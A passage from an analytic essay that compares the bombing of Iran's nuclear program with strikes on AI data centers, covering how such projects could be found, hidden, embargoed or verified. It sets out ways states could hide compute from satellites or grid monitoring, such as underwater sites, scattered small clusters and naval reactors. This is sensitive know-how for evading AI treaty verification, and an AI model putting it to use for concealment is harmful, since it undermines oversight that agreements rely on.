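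Iran stores most of the uranium in cylinders about the size of a scuba tank, so it is easy to move if people can reach it. Ynet's *US intelligence* report in March 2026, citing The New York Times, described a very narrow access point through which Iran might be able to retrieve the uranium at Isfahan. American agencies were watching the site and expected to notice an attempt.

These cylinders matter to Iran much as copied model weights would matter to an AI project whose data centers had been bombed. They hold the product of years of work by machines that no longer exist, and they would fit on a truck. The main difference is that uranium can't be copied to many places as weights can, so Iran has to guard the only stock it has.

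Iran also needs some working centrifuges. Its uranium needs so little further enrichment that a small fraction of the 22,000 centrifuges it lost would be enough. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association told Price and colleagues in June 2025 that if Iran had hidden centrifuges, it could build a small secret plant and quickly bring the uranium to weapons grade. Nobody can show that the bombs destroyed every centrifuge in the country. The IAEA lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, and over the next four years Iran could have made thousands that never appeared at a declared plant. Vice President JD Vance argued that the stockpile no longer mattered because Iran couldn't enrich it to 90% or turn it into a weapon, which would be a good argument if no centrifuges had survived.

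### How long would industrial enrichment take to restore?

Iran lost most of the supply chain for enrichment as well as the installed machines. Besides Natanz and Fordow, the attackers hit the plant that makes uranium hexafluoride, the yellowcake plant and at least two of the workshops where Iran made centrifuges. Iranian officials have said the country stopped enriching because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

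There is no good public estimate of how long Iran would need to rebuild all this, but its own history gives a very rough idea. Iran began installing centrifuges in the underground halls at Natanz in 2007 and had about 19,000 in the country by 2013, or roughly 3,000 a year. At that pace it would need about seven years to install 22,000 again. It could restore the same output sooner, because its newer models each do several times as much work as the ones it was installing then, and its engineers have done the job before. But damaged factories and further bombing could slow the work, and Iran faced neither in 2007.

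"Several years" therefore seems a fair guess for a full restoration in peacetime. But Iran might not want one, because it can make a bomb without an industry and a large new plant would be an obvious target. The lack of visible rebuilding over the past 17 months is stronger evidence that Iran expects another attack than that it lacks the engineering ability to rebuild.

### The killing of scientists

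Israel also killed many of the people who knew how to build a weapon. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* puts the number killed in June 2025 at almost 20. The Israeli military named 11 of them, and journalists identified the others. Many of their relatives died in the same attacks.

These killings mainly affect the last steps, in which engineers turn weapons-grade uranium into a working device. A country can buy or build more centrifuges, but relatively few Iranians had worked on the device. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching* reports that Israeli intelligence had concluded years earlier that a small group, possibly fewer than forty people, together had the knowledge to build one. If that number is right, and if all of those killed in June 2025 belonged to the group, Israel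 killed about half of its members in 12 days. Both conditions are doubtful, since the number comes from Israel.

In December 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) argued that the killings did real damage because the weapons program was small and secretive, and much of its knowledge was in people's heads. MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect this kind of knowledge to be the hardest to recover. David Albright, who runs the institute, told Slattery and colleagues that "knowledge can't be bombed", but he thinks that know-how can be destroyed and that Iran can now be much less sure a bomb would work as intended.

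Israel also targeted written records. According to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, Israel struck two universities with links to the program and a Tehran headquarters whose basement may have held a copy of the nuclear archive. It also threatened on social media to kill any scientist who resumed weapons work. Iran moved surviving scientists into guarded villas.

Zarka claimed that the killings would make it "almost" impossible for Iran to build a weapon from whatever had survived the bombing. Other analysts thought that Iran had enough trained people to replace the dead, so the killings would slow the program without ending it. Israel is the main suspect in an earlier attack of this kind, the 2020 killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear weapons expert. One analyst told UNB that such attacks "delayed Iran's progress but didn't stop it".

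The killings and strikes on weapons facilities continued in 2026. On May 8, *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reported a new assessment by Albright's institute that Iran's ability to develop a weapon had suffered a major setback. Four days earlier, Reuters had reported that the American estimate hadn't changed. The two findings could both hold if American analysts think some other step would take Iran longer than the weapons work, or if they had already allowed for the losses of 2025. One side may also be wrong. The institute knows the program very well, but it has long argued for a hard line on Iran, and the American agencies haven't published their reasoning.

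No public source estimates how many months of delay the deaths caused. We can say only that they probably delay a reliable weapon more than a crude one, and that they have almost no effect on the uranium.

### What the inspectors no longer know

Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iran's enriched uranium. The agency's standard is to verify highly enriched uranium every month, because a country could quickly turn it into a bomb. It has not done so in Iran for more than 17 months.

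The IAEA stopped inspections when the bombing began, and Iran suspended cooperation by law on July 2, 2025. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspectors could return, but Iran ended the agreement in November after the agency's board passed a resolution against Iran. Some inspections continued, and by late February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). They had visited none of the damaged ones. Since the second war began, they have inspected only the power plant at Bushehr, most recently in September.

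The IAEA's latest report, sent to member states on November 13, 2026, repeats that the agency cannot verify the stockpile. Iran told the agency that it would not even discuss inspections while the American president kept threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its program, and asked for guarantees that the IAEA's information would stay confidential. Iran has reason to worry about confidentiality, since an inspector's confirmation of where the uranium is could be used to target the next strike. But a government that was secretly moving the uranium would also have reason to refuse inspections.

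The IAEA is particularly concerned about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel attacked that morning. Seventeen months later, the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is inside the tunnel complex that the Americans struck. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked but did not describe the damage. If the plant was finished and survived, Iran could have centrifuges and 60% enriched uranium in the same mountain, and the American estimate would be too long. If the plant was an empty hall, as it may well have been, the estimate changes little.

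At an IAEA board meeting on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, quotes their argument that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning to the bombed nuclear sites.

After the strike on the Osirak reactor, Iraq hid a new nuclear program from inspectors who were still in the country. Iran has fewer inspectors to deceive but is under far more foreign surveillance than Iraq was.

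### What satellites show

Without inspections, the public evidence comes mostly from satellite images. In February 2026, before the second war, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, along with activity at Natanz and Fordow whose purpose it couldn't determine. A commercial image from February 1 showed a new roof over a destroyed building at Isfahan. The roof could be part of repairs, or it could be there to hide people searching the rubble for equipment.

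Images from June and July showed no sign of repairs at the three main sites, Isfahan, Fordow and Natanz. At Parchin, a military complex that the IAEA has linked to past weapons research, workers had covered bomb holes and brought in concrete mixers. CNN analyzed the images with Albright's institute, and the Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* summarized the findings.

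The busiest site is Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex about two kilometers south of Natanz. Iran announced it in 2020 as an underground replacement for a centrifuge assembly workshop that saboteurs had wrecked. Estimates of its depth range from 80 to 100 meters, but they are based on how much rock Iran has removed, which doesn't show where the tunnels go. Accounts differ on whether anyone has bombed it. CNN described repeated strikes on the site, while CSIS counted it among the few nuclear facilities the United States had not struck.

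CSIS, a Washington research institute, compared six years of radar and optical images of the mountain. Iran dug heavily until April 2024 and then slowed down for a while. After the June 2025 strikes it finished a security fence and strengthened several tunnel entrances. From January 2026 the images showed more road activity than in any earlier period, with new concrete on the roads and entrances. Workers were also clearing away excavated rock, which suggests they had mostly stopped digging and begun fitting out the inside. The work continued during the weeks when the June memorandum required Iran to leave its nuclear program as it was.

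Israeli intelligence believes that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain after the June 2025 war (Norman, Peled and Ward, 2026, *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain*). If true, Iran has more than enough centrifuges for one bomb. CSIS could neither confirm nor rule out the move. It doubted that Iran was enriching uranium there yet, because construction was continuing and there was no sign of the tighter security that a working plant would need. Centrifuges are also much easier to store than to run, and they are delicate, so some may not have survived the move.

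In December 2025, Iran began visible work at another site, near Behjatabad, about 62 kilometers from both Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. By November 24, 2026, the site had at least four active tunnel entrances. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, quotes Albright's institute as saying a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out". An analyst at another think tank thought the site looked more like a missile base.

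Iran's intentions have also become harder to judge. Ali Khamenei, whom the attackers killed on the first day of the 2026 war, had ruled that nuclear weapons were contrary to Islam. His son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, has said nothing publicly about the bomb. Iran repeated its promise never to acquire one in the June memorandum, which Mojtaba Khamenei approved but said he disagreed with in principle. Ynet reported that American intelligence had concluded by July that he was open to obtaining a bomb.

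On November 26, Trump said the United States would "definitely hit Pickaxe Mountain" if it attacked Iran again, but that it had seen no "real activity" there recently. The latest images in the CSIS study are from August, so the work may have since slowed or moved to parts of the mountain that aren't visible to satellites.

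## Could an attacker keep an AI project from rebuilding?

After a single strike, an AI project recovers once it has new chips and a powered building to put them in. To delay it longer, the attacker would have to bomb the replacements too, cut off the supply of chips, or use the delay to negotiate limits. In the simulation of strikes on the United States and China, the longest delays came from a campaign that continued indefinitely and destroyed 90% of each month's new compute. A real attacker could do that only if it knew where the new chips were.

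### Finding a rebuilt data center

A large data center is hard to hide. It needs a substation and high-voltage lines to bring in electricity, and rows of chillers or cooling towers because nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Satellites can photograph all of this during construction, months before the chips are switched on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, has drafted a treaty to halt the most advanced AI development. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), points out that even public satellite images show the power lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much electricity as a large data center.

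Buying chips also leaves traces. MIRI's researchers propose collecting several years of sales records from chip manufacturers and distributors, and they expect that even classified government programs bought most of their chips through traceable channels. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests using the records of companies that supply data centers with other specialized equipment. Some attackers could get these records more easily than others. For example, the American government can ask Nvidia who its customers are, while China would have to steal that information.

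The physical signs of a data center get weaker as the site gets smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit for satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. It cites a program for finding data centers in satellite images that recognized every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling equipment, and very few American commercial buildings of that size have a cooling tower. The table shows how detectable sites of other sizes are if nobody tries to hide them.

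| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Would satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | Large banks of towers or chillers | Almost certainly |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Towers or chillers too big for the building | Usually |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Seldom |
| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | No |

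Spotting a data center is also easier than finding out who uses it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts, and from above they look much like AI sites. If a bombed project rents space in an existing commercial data center, there is no new construction to photograph. The attacker would need spies or intercepted messages to learn which building had a new tenant. Otherwise it would have to bomb data centers that mostly serve other people.

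### How much compute could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They also derive a rough ceiling of about a million H100-equivalents on hidden compute. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million in total and has traced 15.7 million to an owner, and researchers could probably trace all but about a million of the rest.

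AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a proposal for a US-China deal to slow AI development, includes a lower estimate. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear proof of cheating. By Epoch's count, that is 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* restates the estimate as the share of existing chips the two governments could track down, about 98.5%. But these figures assume that both governments cooperate with the search. A state hiding chips from an enemy could bar inspectors and order its companies to keep quiet, so it could probably hide more.

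Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that a run on 100,000 H100-equivalents hidden under the sea would be possible but very awkward. Seawater would provide the cooling, and existing submarine cables carry far more than the 150 to 200 megawatts required. But technicians in a large cluster constantly reseat connectors and clean optical parts, which they can't do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. Satellites probably wouldn't detect the heat from a finished site, but they could monitor the few shipyards able to build the capsules and the 20 to 30 ships able to lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues think a state would do better to use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

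At the other extreme, a project could scatter its chips in very small groups. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) studies groups of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, each group draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use much less at night, and of 796 large buildings with measured data, only six had a comparably steady load. Utilities have caught people through their power use before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at some 4,000 sites, each using about as much as one of these groups. The utility compared the power entering each neighborhood with the total on its customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

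A foreign attacker would find this method much harder to use than a utility would, because the data belong to companies in the country under attack. The method also misses chips that run on private generators, which Parshall leaves for later work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A government with naval reactors could therefore run a fairly large site without drawing power from the grid.

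The amount of compute that can stay hidden also grows. Each year, the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40%, and better algorithms multiply the value of training compute by about 3.5. Together they raise the effective compute that fits into a 10-megawatt building almost fivefold a year. At that rate, a hidden site with a hundredth of the project's former compute could match its old effective compute in about three years, if it kept getting the newest chips and methods. An attacker could therefore rely on satellites alone for roughly three years at most to keep the project below its old level.

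The project would still be far behind any rival free to build openly. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a factor of six, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a smaller slowdown, with a project that has a tenth of its chips working at about a third of its former speed. Neither figure comes from an experiment.

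### Compute breakout time

In arms control, breakout time usually means how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, applies the term to AI, defining it as how long someone would need to carry out a given forbidden activity, such as building a covert data center, making AI chips in secret or training a model above an agreed level. For states to restrain each other by threatening sabotage, each has to notice the activity and stop it within that time.

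Barnett and Scher leave the numbers as research questions, but Parshall's paper allows a rough calculation. Parshall estimates that a training run of 10²⁷ operations, about twice Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, would take 20,000 H100s two years. The same run would take about five months on 100,000 chips and about two weeks on a million. If better algorithms reduced the work 3.5-fold, the run on 100,000 chips would take six weeks.

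Governments don't usually act that fast. Israeli agents reportedly obtained photographs of the inside of Syria's reactor in March 2007, and Israel bombed it six months later. That was quick enough because the reactor wasn't running yet. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could finish a training run in six months, and its owner could then copy the weights to other sites.

Barnett and Scher worry most about a project that already has AI able to do AI research, because it might break out very quickly even with little compute. They suggest states might have to delete such systems and go back to weaker ones, but they see no easy way to check that nobody had kept a copy. An attacker also can't destroy a copy of the weights it doesn't know about. Once a project has such a model, repeated strikes on its data centers may come too late to matter much.

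### Can the attacker keep striking?

Barnett and Scher also ask whether repeated sabotage is viable. Each side would gradually use up its methods while the other improved its defenses, and eventually none might work. The threat of sabotage would then no longer deter anyone. This seems most likely for cyberattacks, because engineers can usually fix a weakness once someone has exploited it. The same type of missile that destroys one data center will generally work on the next, unless the owner has hidden the new one, buried it or surrounded it with air defenses.

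The effect of repeated strikes depends on how quickly the project rebuilds and how quickly the attacker responds. Suppose the project can install a new cluster in an existing hall in two months, and the attacker takes six months to find and destroy it. The cluster then works for six months out of every eight, so the project loses a quarter of its computing time, along with the chips destroyed in each strike. If the project instead spends a year building a new campus where satellites can see it, the attacker can wait until the campus is nearly finished and destroy it before it does any computing. Repeated strikes would therefore be much better at preventing the project from rebuilding very large sites than at stopping work at medium-sized ones.

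The cost of replacing the chips might not ruin the project. At the prices Epoch uses, the servers and networks for 100,000 H100-equivalents cost a little over $2 billion, and the largest companies could pay that several times a year. Getting the chips would be harder than paying for them, because suppliers might not want to keep sending scarce hardware to sites that were likely to be bombed.

The best historical evidence for repeated attacks is the Allied campaign against Norway's heavy water plant, which continued until Germany gave up on the plant. But the Allies were already at war with Germany. When Israel and the United States returned to bomb Iran in 2026, Iran had no nuclear weapons and its air defenses were badly weakened. If the United States and China bombed each other's data centers, every further strike would again risk turning the conflict nuclear. Either government might take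 that risk once, in what it saw as an emergency, but it seems unlikely to do so every few months for years.

### Going underground

A government that expected more bombs could put its next data center under a mountain, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this is impractical. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, so a two-year project would take six to ten years. They put the total cost at several hundred billion dollars, some of which would otherwise have bought chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling a small one. If the project later needed ten times as many chips, enlarging the cavern would be prohibitively difficult. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during the long construction or threaten something else the state valued.

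The difficulty of expanding a cavern may be the strongest of these points. The record for compute at a single site has been doubling every seven months, so a cavern designed for today's largest cluster would be far too small by the time it opened, unless the rest of the world had slowed down as well.

But these arguments compare a buried data center with an ordinary one, and if a state has just been bombed, a new ordinary data center might not survive long enough to be useful. Several hundred billion dollars is also less daunting than it was when the paper came out in early 2025, because the world now spends close to a trillion dollars a year on AI chips and data centers. Iran, a far poorer country, dug Fordow and kept working at Pickaxe Mountain after Fordow was bombed. A state could save years of digging by starting with an old mine. Norway's Lefdal Mine Datacenter has operated in a former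 olivine mine since 2017, with cooling water from a fjord, though it is much smaller than the leading AI sites.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that digging would still use up time and money the project could have spent on research. They also think a state that buried its project and refused to negotiate would show its rivals that it meant to win at any cost.

The attacker might therefore gain several years just because the other side had started digging. But the attacker could also see that it would lose its chance to strike once the site opened, which would give it a strong reason to attack again shortly before then. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree in advance not to build such sites. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defenses so that each would stay vulnerable to the other.

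### Cutting off supplies

An attacker that controls the supply of chips may not have to find the new sites. The United States is in the best position to do this. It can forbid exports of American chips, press the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to withhold machines, memory and manufacturing, and use its new rule on remote access to stop cloud companies from renting to the bombed project. These measures don't kill anyone, and a government can keep them in place for years. If they worked perfectly, a country without its own chip industry could not replace the chips it had lost.

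Past American controls on chip sales to China have leaked badly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The ads implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although the researchers warn that the data are patchy and probably unreliable. Some smugglers relabeled their shipments as tea or toys.

Much of the leakage was legal. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 37,500 H100-equivalents. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years.

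After a strike, the attacker would presumably enforce its controls much more strictly than the United States has so far. Japan is an American ally and would find it hard to let a Chinese project use those chips during a confrontation with Washington. Customs officers would also have more reason to search cargo for smuggled chips. But smugglers could charge more, and the Chinese government would be helping them.

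Even a perfect embargo would not stop a country that makes its own chips. Huawei accounted for about 6% of the chips sold in 2025. If it also accounted for 6% of the computing power sold, it was selling roughly 60,000 H100-equivalents a month, more than three times the average rate of smuggling. A Chinese project that received all of them could assemble 100,000 in under two months. Barnett and Scher warn that once countries have their own chip production, the world loses its opportunity to control AI through a few foreign suppliers. To keep such a country from rebuilding, the attacker would also have to bomb its chip factories, which would mean a much bigger war.

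Chip factories are easy to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because the process is too large and complex. Older and simpler factories might become good enough as algorithms improve, but they would still be easier to spot than the data centers that used their chips.

China has less power to cut off an American project. It has no control over Nvidia, and could stop TSMC's deliveries only by blockading or attacking Taiwan. But it makes many of the generators and transformers that an American company would need for repairs. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports a warning that China would probably delay those shipments, especially if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. Some of this equipment already takes several years to arrive, so a quiet slowdown could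 set back rebuilding considerably and would be hard to prove. American companies could respond by taking equipment from unfinished data centers, which would work for one bombed campus but not for twenty.

### Using the delay to negotiate

None of these methods works indefinitely, so supporters of deterrence mostly see sabotage as a way to gain time for an agreement. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the threat of attack gives states leverage to demand inspections. A government that lets inspectors confirm that its data centers serve only ordinary customers has less reason to fear a strike. The inspector might be an AI system that reads the code on site and reports only whether the project follows the rules, so that no foreign engineer sees any secrets.

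Such an agreement would take time to prepare. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), states could probably verify rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One version would require them to install monitoring hardware in the data centers and build a shared facility that both sides trusted. A six-month delay would be far too short to do this from scratch, but it might be enough if engineers had already developed the equipment and only the political decision remained.

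The two sides might settle for limits they could check from a distance. In the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. War on the Rocks points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

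An AI treaty on the same pattern would limit only data centers large enough for satellites to find. Countries could agree on it quickly, but it would need stricter limits or inspections within a few years, because the effective compute at hidden sites would grow almost fivefold each year. MIRI's draft treaty is far stricter but still has gaps. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that it did not deal adequately with training spread over many clusters too small to require registration.

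An attack may also make the target less willing to sign an inspection agreement. Inspectors would learn where the surviving chips are, and the target would have to trust that nobody would pass this on to the attacker. Iran has refused inspections partly for that reason. Delaney notes that American leaders might reject even a sensible settlement because accepting it would look weak. The history of bombed nuclear programs is also discouraging, since inspectors got full access to Iraq only after it had lost a war, and to Syria only after its government had fallen.

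Whether the target rebuilds also depends on what the attacker offers in return for not rebuilding. If the attacker kept building its own AI after destroying the target's data centers, the target would have a strong reason to rebuild in secret. *Against racing to AGI* argues that preventive war is more likely when a state can't credibly promise not to use advanced AI to dominate others. After a strike, the attacker would have to make that promise as well, and also promise not to bomb again.

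Delaney still thinks a joint slowdown is possible. A Chinese government frightened enough to attack American data centers would probably also accept limits on its own, and American leaders could present the slowdown as a response to their own worries about safety. Both governments could make such an offer more easily before an attack than after one. Barnett and Scher suggest starting with modest agreements, such as a ban on data centers in bunkers or on submarines, and a system for tracking AI chips. If the major powers began tracking chips now, a later secret project would have far fewer untracked chips to use.
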